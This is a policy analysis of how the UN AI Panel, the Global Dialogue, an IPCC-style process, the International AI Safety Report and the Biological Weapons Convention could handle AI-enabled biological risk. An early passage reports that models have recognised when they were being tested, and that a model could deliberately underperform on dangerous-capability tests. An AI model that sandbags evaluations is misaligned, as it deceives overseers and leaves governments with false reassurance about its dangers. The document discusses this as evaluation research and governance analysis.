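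The Panel also wrote that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. It contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent parties assess. A government virologist could therefore disagree with a company's conclusion about a model but lack the data to show why.

The Panel cites research in which AI models recognised that they were being tested, and warns that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, either because someone instructed it to or on its own. If a model did this on a virology test, its low score would not be reassuring, even if the test were well designed. A high score on such a test would still be good evidence of ability, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks.

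The Panel judged that developers have "almost none" of the ability to prevent misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, that they have with models they keep on their own servers. Anthropic's biology classifiers work because requests to Fable 5 pass through the company's systems. Someone running a downloaded model can remove its safeguards without the developer knowing. A boundary observed only by companies with closed models would therefore stop being effective once an open model reached the same level of ability in biology. Any international advice on the boundary would have to cover the release of open models as well as chatbots' answers.

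The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. It does not say whether this holds for biology. If it does, a safeguard that a company tested mainly in English could fail for a user writing in Tigrinya, and the company's average results would probably not show the failure.

### The military limit

In section 4.2, the Panel explains that it left out military AI and lethal autonomous weapons because the Assembly limited its mandate to the non-military domain. It also treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate, "to the extent that they concern military domain". The passage it quotes from the resolution does not mention biology, so applying the limit to biological misuse is the Panel's own interpretation, though a natural one, since such misuse can involve weapons.

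The limit is easy to apply to a private group that asks a commercial chatbot for help with a known biological agent, because the users and the product are civilian and the purpose is criminal. The Panel could review the research on how much such help adds, compare how well different safeguards stop it, and describe the rules that countries have adopted. If a government turned out to be secretly paying the group, the Panel's assessment of the safeguards would still hold, because the chatbot would have given the same answers and its safeguards would have failed in the same way.

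A state laboratory's work is much harder to classify as civilian or military. Government scientists might use an AI model to predict how a dangerous virus could change, so that vaccine makers can prepare, but the same predictions could help someone design a virus that escapes existing vaccines. The work would look civilian under a health ministry and military under a defence ministry, but a health ministry could host a secret weapons programme, and armed forces have ordinary reasons to want vaccines for their soldiers.

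The Biological Weapons Convention judges work with dangerous agents by its purpose, not by who owns the laboratory, and allows it for protective and other peaceful purposes. The Panel would therefore have to know the laboratory's purpose before it could decide whether the case fell within its mandate. But other governments would be disputing that purpose, and the Panel has no inspectors and no access to intelligence. In practice, it would probably either decide based on the ministry's name or leave the case alone.

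The Panel could avoid some of the difficulty by assessing tools instead of users. Research on how accurately an AI model predicts changes in viruses is the same whether a vaccine company, a health ministry or an army uses the model. The words "to the extent" in section 4.2 seem to allow this. A thematic brief could describe what biological AI tools can do and how reliable they are without accusing any state.

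Such a brief would still leave out the threat from government programmes, which have the trained staff, equipment and money that the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial lacked, and could make much better use of an advanced model. A threat assessment would normally identify who has the means in Section 1.1, but the Panel can do so only for private actors.

The Panel's remit would be adequate for a government worried mainly about lone actors, but of very little use to one worried about a rival's laboratories.

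There are still good reasons for the limit. Governments guard military research closely, and many would probably not have accepted a scientific panel that could comment on it. Panel members from rival powers would also find it hard to discuss any state's laboratories without starting a dispute between governments. But the limit leaves the military uses of AI in biology to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. The Global Dialogue can't take them up either, because the Assembly put it under the same limit.

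### Planned briefs and the 2027 report

The Panel could return to biology in a thematic brief at any time. In July it said it had in mind briefs on the environment, child safety, and governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness. It also mentioned possible briefs on AI in space, quantum technology, courts and legal systems, and financial markets. It did not list biology, but it wrote that its plans were not limited to these subjects.

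The first brief was about the Hugging Face breach and covered none of them. A serious incident involving AI and a pathogen would probably prompt a brief just as quickly, but that would be a bad way for the Panel to start on biology. In its FAQ, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes itself as an early-warning system, and a warning about a pandemic is of little use once people are infected.

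The planned brief on governance instruments would be a more natural place to address biological risk. The Panel counted over 40 types of instrument, including laws, technical standards and voluntary company commitments, and found that they rarely come with any measure of whether they work in practice. The rules behind Anthropic's biology classifiers would be a good case to study. Anthropic has published how many fewer biology requests it diverts since it rewrote those rules, and the Panel could examine how the change affected the number of dangerous requests that get through.

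Governments could also ask the Panel for a brief on biology. The Panel wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States" and will take account of the Global Dialogue's outcomes. A request from several governments in different regions would be hard to ignore and would help the Panel justify spending time on a subject few of its members know.

In its press release of 1 July, the United Nations (2026) called the 2027 report the Panel's first comprehensive one, so its coverage of biological risk could be fuller than the thin coverage in the preliminary report. The Panel also described the July report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts. If it wants virologists and biosecurity specialists to contribute to the 2027 report, it will need to bring them in well before drafting starts, which the six-week writing period in 2026 did not allow.

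Even a thorough chapter on biology would not include policy recommendations. At the July press conference, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and make it less useful as scientific evidence. For the same reason, the Panel would not propose an expert body on AI and biology. Ressa said that governments would discuss what to do in Geneva, where the Panel was about to give them its report at the Global Dialogue.

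## The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

Governments respond to the Panel's reports at the Global Dialogue. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* quotes its mandate, which is to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions on AI governance, so that AI contributes to development and narrows digital divides. According to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025), the subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in countries' capacity, the compatibility of national rules, human rights and open-source development. Biological risk is not on the list, although it would fit under safe AI. The meeting can last at most two days.

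Governments can't make rules at the Dialogue. The first one ended with a summary by the two diplomats who chaired it, and governments do not negotiate the wording of such summaries. Even if every delegation had agreed that AI models should withhold help with dangerous pathogens, no company or government would have had to change anything.

### The first meeting in Geneva

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, ran six months of consultations before the meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and regulate AI. Most other groups put safety first. Anyone who wants governments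 to spend time on AI and biology is competing with capacity-building, which governments care about more.

Delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, gives around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries. By either count of countries, many of the delegations probably came from the 118 countries that the UN had found missing from earlier international work on AI.

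After the opening speeches, the Panel had an hour to present its *Preliminary Report*, and statements by governments and others followed. The organisers divided most of the remaining time among four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. Under the plan described in Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, a government and a non-government representative co-chaired each discussion. The discussions ran two at a time, so a delegation with one AI specialist had to choose between the discussions on safety and human rights.

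Panel members also spoke in the safety discussion. One of them, Bilge Demirkoz, had three minutes to explain where the lack of shared evidence was causing problems. She described the evidence dilemma and said that companies mostly test their own systems, but the moderator stopped her as she turned to who bears the costs. In one more minute at the end, she talked about developing countries, women and children, disinformation and mental health.

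Another Panel member, a researcher at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, said governments should not allow the deployment of a system whose risk exceeds a threshold they have set, and that independent third parties should take part in evaluations. Members speaking for themselves can evidently recommend policies, which the Panel cannot do in its reports. This would be useful in biology if any member had the background to make such a recommendation.

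### What speakers said about biology

The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript of the safety discussion, contains no mention of biological weapons, biosecurity or pandemics by speakers on the two panels or in the first round of statements from the floor, although the session was the natural place to raise them. Those speakers included officials from Brazil, France, Japan, Latvia, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the EU. Latvia's representative cited biology as an area that benefits from AI, which has predicted the structures of proteins that can help in designing new cures.

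France came closest to raising biosecurity. Its delegate said that companies were withdrawing AI models they considered too dangerous for anyone to use, but did not say what the dangers were. He asked governments to take up independent evaluation before release. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, co-chaired the session with Costa Rica. She wanted precautionary action on the most severe risks, based on independent expert advice, and the only vulnerable group she named was children.

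Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation WITNESS, argued against prioritising catastrophic risk. He said the most widespread harm was already here, because people can no longer tell which images and recordings are real. Governments will probably prefer to focus on problems their citizens already complain about, but how common a harm is is a poor guide to its importance when one of the risks is a pandemic.

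UN Secretary-General António Guterres did not mention biological risk in his opening speech, which the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. He summarised the Panel's report as three warnings, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power and the loss of truth, although the report's executive summary had named biotechnology among the fields in which AI could help novices do harm. Guterres also called for common baselines and testing methods for the most advanced systems, which could cover biology if governments wanted them to.

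In its *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) statement, the European Union presented biotechnology only as an opportunity. The EU said AI was speeding up protein design, finding new uses for existing drugs and allowing experiments on digital models of the human body before clinical trials. Its example of AI as a weapon was attacks on power grids.

Governments also had about three and a half hours for statements in the plenary sessions, where a minister may have mentioned biological risk, but it was clearly not a main theme of the meeting. The Panel's four sentences on the subject gave delegations little to respond to, and the harm is hard to demonstrate. Celeste Saulo, who heads the World Meteorological Organization, told the safety session that people come to trust forecasts by checking them against the weather, but a forecast of biological misuse can't be checked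 that way without waiting for an attack.

The most explicit request came from civil society after the meeting. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written by five coalitions and published on 31 July, asked the co-chairs to list cases with clear or emerging consensus for a ban or moratorium. Its examples included mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and AI systems that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

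As written, the request would be hard to apply to biology. It does not define what counts as a meaningful enhancement, and OpenAI's outside experts could not agree on that question, which they discussed as uplift. The coalitions also asked for limits on both systems and uses, which have very different effects in biology. Banning a system that could help make a weapon might also keep vaccine researchers from using it, while banning a harmful use would leave developers to decide which requests the ban covers.

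### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September, nine weeks after the meeting, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. A month before the summary appeared, Anthropic had already loosened Fable 5's biology restrictions for users worldwide.

The co-chairs identified four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

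- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Lasting gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so closing them needs sustained investment and cooperation.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
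- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of the four mentions biological weapons or dangerous capabilities, and all are so general that few governments would object to them. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. A new expert body for biology would be one such institutional form, so the first Dialogue left governments no closer to agreeing on it.

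Harm to children is the only specific harm in the four points. Child safety had a powerful sponsor in Guterres, who proposed in his speech an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for companies. It also involves harm that people in every country have seen, and it does not involve any state's weapons. Biological misuse lacks the last two advantages, and gaining them would be harder than finding a sponsor.

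### How participants judged the meeting

Many governments valued the Dialogue mainly because they took part on equal terms. Pakistan's representative said a few states and companies were setting the standards for trustworthy AI through national safety institutes, in which most of the world has no voice. He asked for safety norms to come from UN processes where all nations are equal participants. Brazil wanted developing countries to help write the rules as well as follow them.

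These complaints apply to biology, though neither speaker mentioned it. A stricter hazard boundary could deny a laboratory in Karachi or São Paulo help it needs for legitimate research, so governments worried about access to AI have reason to care where companies draw that boundary. They might also suspect that an international body would only add to the restrictions.

In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research organisation, also welcomed the wider participation. They noted that more than half the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they thought the meeting was too vague about who was responsible for the harms under discussion, including AI companies and the governments that promote their products. They also wrote that many of the harms had been documented before the Geneva meeting, and that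 the UN lacks the authority to turn the discussions into enforceable commitments. They added that the United States stayed outside the process or at its margins.

Their criticism about repetition applies less to biology than to most of the agenda. The evidence on how much AI helps novices in the laboratory is thin and disputed, so governments have good reason to discuss it before they make rules. Two days would still be too little if prepared statements took up most of the time. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had warned against that in January.

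The safety session had some of this problem. Speakers on its first panel had three minutes each, microphones switched off automatically during statements from the floor, and several listed speakers were absent when the chairs called them. The organisers did set aside four minutes for participants to talk to a stranger about their top priority. The civil society coalitions said that governments and others had limited opportunities to engage with each other directly, and that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented.

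A researcher at an Indian centre for responsible AI could not attend because she could not get a visa at short notice. The colleague who spoke in her place said this showed how hard it is for people from poorer countries to take part. In an event report, the Global Network Initiative complained more broadly that international AI forums have not shown participants how their contributions affect the results.

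The EU had decided to judge the meeting's success by how clearly participants described the opportunities and problems, and by their willingness to keep working together. The first Dialogue arguably met this modest standard, since governments from almost every region came and a second meeting is going ahead. It achieved very little by the standard of Aneja and Gupta, who wanted binding obligations on companies and governments.

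### Asking the Panel for work on biology

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The President of the General Assembly appointed them on 16 October 2026. Besides running the meeting, they must consult governments and try to reach common understandings on priorities for international AI governance. The result will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

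The formal link between the two bodies is that the Panel must present its findings at every meeting of the Dialogue. A request from the Dialogue to the Panel would rely on the Panel's offer to take on new tasks from member states. The quickest way to make one would be informal. During the consultations, a few governments from different regions could ask for a thematic brief on AI and biology, and Williams and Cha could pass the request to the Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa. Only the Panel would then have to agree, since it decides when a brief is necessary. The United States could not block the request, although the Panel would still depend on American companies for much of the evidence.

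A request from all governments together would carry more weight but would be much harder to get. If the co-chairs followed the consensus rule, one government's objection could keep biology off the list of priorities. That government might argue that the subject belongs under the Biological Weapons Convention, or that it breaches the limit to non-military matters. The consultations could also run past the May meeting, since their deadline is the September review.

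Governments could instead put the request in a General Assembly resolution, which needs a majority rather than unanimity. The divided vote in November on Russia's draft suggests that such a resolution could pass but make the Panel appear to serve one side. For a first brief on biology, I expect the informal route to work better.

The timetable is tight even for that. A request that reached the Panel in January would leave it about four months. The Panel took three months to complete its first report, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Its members would also be drafting their annual report and would have to find outside biologists to help with the brief.

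What the Panel could contribute would also depend on how the request was worded. The Center on International Cooperation proposed in January that the Panel and regulators develop a common framework for testing advanced models, with shared risk categories and rules on when companies must disclose results. The Panel has no mandate to test models, so it could contribute only a review of existing tests. Costa Rica's request in Geneva was closer to the Panel's job. It asked that governments develop shared terms and comparable risk classifications before the 2027 Dialogue.

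The Panel could answer that request with a brief comparing how companies define dangerous biological capability, as in OpenAI's High category and Anthropic's CB-1 level. The brief could explain where the definitions differ and what evidence supports each, without recommending a threshold or discussing any state's laboratories.

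## The climate panel as a model, and the International AI Safety Report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, and people who want an international expert body on AI often cite it as the model. Like the UN's AI Panel, it reviews existing research and does not make rules. But governments take part in every stage of an IPCC report, including the wording of its summary, and they have no such role in the AI Panel's reports. They do not approve the *International AI Safety Report* either. Yoshua Bengio also chairs that report, which had appeared twice before the AI Panel published anything.

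### How the IPCC writes a report

Governments decide whether the IPCC will write a report and what it will cover. Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2018), the process begins with a scoping meeting to prepare an outline, which governments then negotiate in detail. According to Third World Network, a research and advocacy organisation, governments discussing the outline of the next report on physical climate science argued about how to treat tipping points and whether to use the word "storyline". Some delegates wanted a whole chapter on monsoons.

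Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the scientists who lead the IPCC choose among them. The IPCC (2024) describes the next steps in a fact sheet on its review process:

1. The authors write a first draft from the published literature. Any expert who registers can comment on it.
2. They write a second draft, along with a short summary for policymakers. Experts and governments review both at the same time.
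3. They write a final draft, and governments send written comments on the summary.
4. Governments meet to approve the summary line by line, with authors in the room.

IPCC authors must give a written answer to every comment on the first two drafts. The panel received 206,478 comments in all for its sixth assessment, which ended in 2023.

Line-by-line approval applies only to the summary. In a separate fact sheet, the IPCC (2024) explains that the participating countries must agree on the text, while the authors make sure changes stay consistent with the chapters. Governments then "accept" the full report without discussing its wording. A government can therefore dispute a sentence in the summary but can't rewrite the chapter behind it. This protects the science less than it might seem to. Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC that will determine the next* (2024),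 an essay by a researcher who has studied the IPCC for 15 years, notes that most people read only the summary.

### What approval buys

The main benefit of the approval process is that a government whose delegates agreed to every sentence will struggle to dismiss the summary as the opinion of foreign academics. Mach, Freeman and colleagues, who analysed how summaries change during approval, write that the process gives scientists and governments joint ownership of the findings.

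In 2023 governments carried out the first global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. IPCC authors joined the discussions and used the panel's sixth assessment to push back on countries' arguments, according to Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics. In a *Q&A* on the IPCC's current disputes by the climate publication Carbon Brief, Hare says this established that national pledges fell far short of the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

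Agreeing on the evidence did not make governments act on it, because each still sets its own climate targets. A country's commitment to the findings can also lapse when its government changes. American delegates took part in approving the sixth assessment. However, Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the United States did not attend the IPCC's 2025 session in Hangzhou, which took place while President Trump was undoing his predecessor's climate policies.

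Even so, joint approval of findings by governments would have some value in biology. If they had approved a sentence saying that AI models help novices with dangerous laboratory work, none of them could easily tell the others that the problem was speculative.

### What approval costs

Mach and colleagues found that government review generally makes the summaries longer, as delegates add detail and qualifications. Sometimes review also removes material. Carbon Brief, in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, reported that in 2014 delegates could not agree on material about why emissions differ between countries, and it was removed altogether because time was short.

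Approval meetings also run late. The one for the sixth assessment's final report ended 49 hours late, according to IISD, which reports on UN environmental meetings, and this raised concerns about inclusivity. Small delegations often cannot afford to change their flights or have too few people to take turns sleeping. The Hangzhou session overran by more than a day, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after most difficult meeting in China* describes final decisions made without some of the delegates. Under the consensus rule, one objection can block a decision, but a small country cannot object once its delegates have left.

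The most obvious drawback of the IPCC model is the time its assessments take. Carbon Brief's Q&A gives the dates of every IPCC assessment cycle, and the lengths in the last column are calculated from those dates.

| Cycle | Start | Time taken to agree a timetable | Final report | Length of cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | 7 months | August 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | February 1992 | 16 months | December 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
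| Third | September 1997 | 13 months | September 2001 | 4 years |
| Fourth | April 2002 | 20 months | November 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | April 2008 | 17 months | November 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | 23 months | March 2023 | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh | July 2023 | Not agreed by December 2026 | Planned for 2029 | About 6 years |

The sixth cycle was unusually long, partly because of the Covid-19 pandemic and partly because the IPCC took on more reports than ever. But cycles had been getting longer since the 1990s.

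In the current IPCC cycle, governments disagree about when to publish the three main reports, on physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to cut emissions. Dozens of countries want all three in 2028, in time for the second global stocktake. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal of those that want the second and third later. They argue that developing countries need more time to review drafts and their researchers need more time to publish work the reports could cite. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, adds that the IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, so the faster schedule would give them less than three years.

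Some observers think the real aim is delay. Kari de Pryck of the University of Geneva, who studies the IPCC, told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, but some of the points about inclusivity were legitimate. The motive makes little difference under the consensus rule, because sincere and tactical objections have the same effect.

In October 2026 governments met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable. They also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC with what Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting called a "serious funding crisis". An online session in early December approved the 2027 budget but postponed the timetable to a March meeting in Singapore. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said the IPCC could continue its work only "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC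 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Authors have kept drafting throughout, so the dispute has so far harmed trust more than the scientific work.

Two features of the IPCC's process would cause extra problems in biology. When the IPCC publishes a report, it also releases the earlier drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. This lets outsiders check how the authors dealt with criticism, and in climate science it does little harm. In biology, a virologist's comment explaining why a draft had underrated an AI model's abilities could be an information hazard. The IPCC also sends the final draft to every member government, and a biological body's members might include one with a secret weapons programme. Such a body could keep some drafts confidential, but it would lose much of the openness that makes people trust the IPCC.

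### The biodiversity platform

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for biodiversity what the IPCC does for climate. In both, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, and a meeting of all member states sets the rules of procedure. But Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says an IPBES assessment cycle takes three years, about half as long as the IPCC's.

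The comparison suggests that government approval accounts for only part of the IPCC's slowness. The IPCC's first cycle took 21 months, which also suggests this, although its authors had far less research to read in 1990. Authors now spend much of their time producing three very large reports and answering tens of thousands of comments on each.

Even three years would be too slow for AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report notes that three years earlier, when ChatGPT launched, leading AI systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams or write working software from simple prompts. By 2026 they could do both. An assessment begun in 2023 on the IPBES schedule would have spent its first year studying systems that few people still used by the time the assessment was published.

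### The 2023 calls for an IPCC for AI

Calls to copy the IPCC became common in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political issue. That October, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in the Financial Times for an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. Later that month, shortly before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed a global panel of experts and named the IPCC as his inspiration.

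Critics objected that climate science has mostly public data and studies something that changes more slowly than AI. Researchers can download temperature records and satellite measurements and check each other's results. The most important evidence about AI belongs to the companies that build it, and Bengio and colleagues write that developers have incentives to keep it proprietary. In biology some of the evidence is also classified, and researchers who test how much a model helps with weapons work may risk breaking national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention.

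AI also changes much faster than the climate. A seven-year-old climate assessment is still mostly right, because the climate changes over decades. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would double twelve times in a seven-year assessment cycle, growing about 4,000-fold.

These are strong reasons not to copy the IPCC's timetable but weaker reasons not to have a panel at all. The secrecy problem even supports having one, since a body backed by governments would be better placed than a university researcher to ask companies for unpublished results. The IPCC has rarely needed to do anything like this, so it offers little guidance on how to do it.

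### A faster variant

Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 asked for a shared assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI, and Bengio agreed to lead it. An interim report came out in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The second followed on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Two short updates came out between the full reports, one in October 2025 on new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and one in November on technical safeguards and risk management.

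Bengio and a team of more than 30 writers decide what goes into each edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. The team then sends a combined draft to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies, and to senior researchers, civil society groups and companies. Most of the panel's members are experts rather than diplomats. Australia's nominee, for example, was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency. The panel gave "technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition, and the writers incorporated comments "where appropriate". Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also commented on drafts that assessed their products. Neither governments nor companies could require a change.

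Governments do not vote on the International AI Safety Report, so they have no obligation to stand by it. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, and had no nominee on the advisory panel. The US government lost nothing by withdrawing, although its absence from the climate panel's Hangzhou session suggests that a right of approval would not have kept it involved.

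### What the 2026 edition found on biology

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, spent about seven pages on biological and chemical risks. Five months later, the AI Panel, also co-chaired by Bengio, gave biological misuse four sentences. The report's writing group had more relevant expertise than the Panel. It included at least two people who had worked on biosecurity, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Nicole Wheeler of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

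The International AI Safety Report states that leading models match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols. But the report treats test scores as weak evidence of real danger, since a person would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill.

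Bengio and colleagues reported mixed evidence on uplift. In one recent study, Anthropic tested its own model and found that models without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on harmless tasks chosen to resemble weapons work. Earlier studies had found no effect or small effects that were mostly not statistically significant. Bengio and colleagues warned that these earlier studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and that their results had quickly become outdated.

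They also covered specialised biological AI tools, which scientists use to predict or design proteins and other molecules. A hazard boundary that covered only chatbots would miss these tools, which get less attention than chatbots but have much weaker safeguards. A survey of 375 such tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, researchers judged that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

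The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had already described growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to weapons development for both novices and experts, but warned that secrecy and bans on testing made the real effect unclear. The second edition has better test results and more examples of companies adding safeguards. The models improved greatly in the year between editions, but the evidence about their real effect, which matters most for the hazard boundary, hardly improved.

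### How the writers handled disagreement

Where experts disagreed, Bengio and colleagues described the positions without choosing between them. Some experts think AI already makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does, while others argue that the remaining practical barriers are a serious challenge for novices. Experts also debate whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or enables people with little knowledge. Developers and regulators need to know that this question is open when they choose what to restrict.

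This was more useful than the AI Panel's single statement that the risk is poorly understood. The AI Panel limited itself to points of broad consensus, while the *Safety Report* could include disagreements among its writers. Government approval doesn't explain the difference, since neither has it.

A reader still can't tell how many experts hold each view, or how large each side thinks the uplift is. Elsewhere, the 2026 edition uses forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to show the range of opinion on AI progress, but its biology section contains none. A survey of virologists and biosecurity specialists would have been a cheap way to fill the gap.

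Timing was a bigger problem. The edition came out in February 2026 but covered research published before December 2025, so it did not include the laboratory trial with novices that Hong and colleagues published that same February. Bengio and colleagues had written that controlled studies and new tests suggested AI could provide "substantially more" help with weapons development than the internet, and that larger studies were needed to confirm this. Hong and colleagues' trial was larger, but its main result neither confirmed nor refuted the claim. Policymakers who read the edition that spring would have had a somewhat more alarming picture than the best available evidence supported. A short update like those of 2025 could have corrected this within weeks.

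### Where the speed came from

The *Safety Report* is fast only partly because governments don't approve it. An approval meeting takes about a week, sometimes a little longer, and the written comments before it take some weeks more. Adding both to the 2026 edition would probably have delayed it by two or three months, a small part of the difference between a one-year cycle and a seven-year one.

Leaving governments out of the earlier stages saved much more time. The team planned the 2026 edition between February and July 2025 and finished it about half a year later, while IPCC governments have spent more than three years on the current timetable alone. But governments fight over outlines and schedules partly because they will have to endorse the result, and many would care less about these early stages if they had no vote at the end. The team was also much smaller than the IPCC's, had only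 one volume to write, and did not have to answer every reviewer in writing.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2025 edition had covered. That was a sensible way to avoid duplicating the AI Panel, and it left more room for biology. But the governments that put capacity-building first in the consultations for the Global Dialogue had no vote on the change. Only three of the 29 nominating countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are in Africa. The British government owns the copyright and its AI Security Institute supplies much of the secretariat, so the series would be at risk if Britain lost interest.

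How much government approval matters for biology depends on who would use the assessment. A company deciding which requests its classifiers should block needs good evidence soon, and has no reason to care whether governments approved the wording. But any government negotiating under the Biological Weapons Convention could reject findings it had no part in approving.

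## The negotiations over a scientific body for the Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have spent more than three years negotiating a scientific advisory body for the treaty. Virologists could sit on it, and it could consider state weapons programmes, which the UN's AI Panel cannot do because its mandate is non-military. But the members decide everything by consensus, and they had not agreed to create the body by the end of their August 2026 session.

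### What the Convention bans and what it lacks

Under the 1972 Convention, states promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans their use. The Convention's ban depends on a laboratory's purpose rather than a list of forbidden organisms, so it also covers pathogens nobody had thought of in 1972, including any designed with AI.

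A breach of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is hard to prove because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment, and the Convention has no inspectors to visit either. Members are supposed to submit regular declarations, known as confidence-building measures, but nobody verifies them and some states struggle to fill in the forms. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), a text by the chair of the current negotiations, would encourage those states to submit partial declarations until they can manage complete ones.

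The Convention also has very few staff. Its secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, has had three full-time posts since 2006, plus a fourth that members approved only for 2023 to 2027. The October 2025 draft would have raised the total to seven, partly to support a scientific body. CBW Events reported that negotiators agreed on the paragraph on staff in February 2026 but left the numbers blank.

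Members meet every five years at a Review Conference, which can make major decisions, and for three days each year in between. Article XII of the Convention requires these reviews to take new science into account, but no permanent group of scientists advises them. Article X gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Developing countries care a great deal about this right, which explains much of the trouble in the current talks.

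### From the failed protocol to the Working Group

In the 1990s, members tried to add a legally binding protocol with verification measures. The Ad Hoc Group that conducted the talks had 38 new working papers to consider at one session alone (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997). The talks ended in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Verification then stayed off the agenda for 21 years.

Members continued to discuss science at expert meetings, but these did not lead to a permanent body. One such meeting took place on two days in July and August 2019 and ended with a factual report of what delegations had discussed (BWC Meeting of Experts, *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts*, 2019).

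The Ninth Review Conference, in late 2022, came close to creating a scientific body. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over it, later said members had not been ready. Instead they set up a Working Group, open to every member, to recommend ways to strengthen the Convention. The group had seven topics to cover, including verification, and two new mechanisms to design. One would review science and technology and advise members. The other would be for international cooperation under Article X and would include a fund for projects in countries that ask for help.

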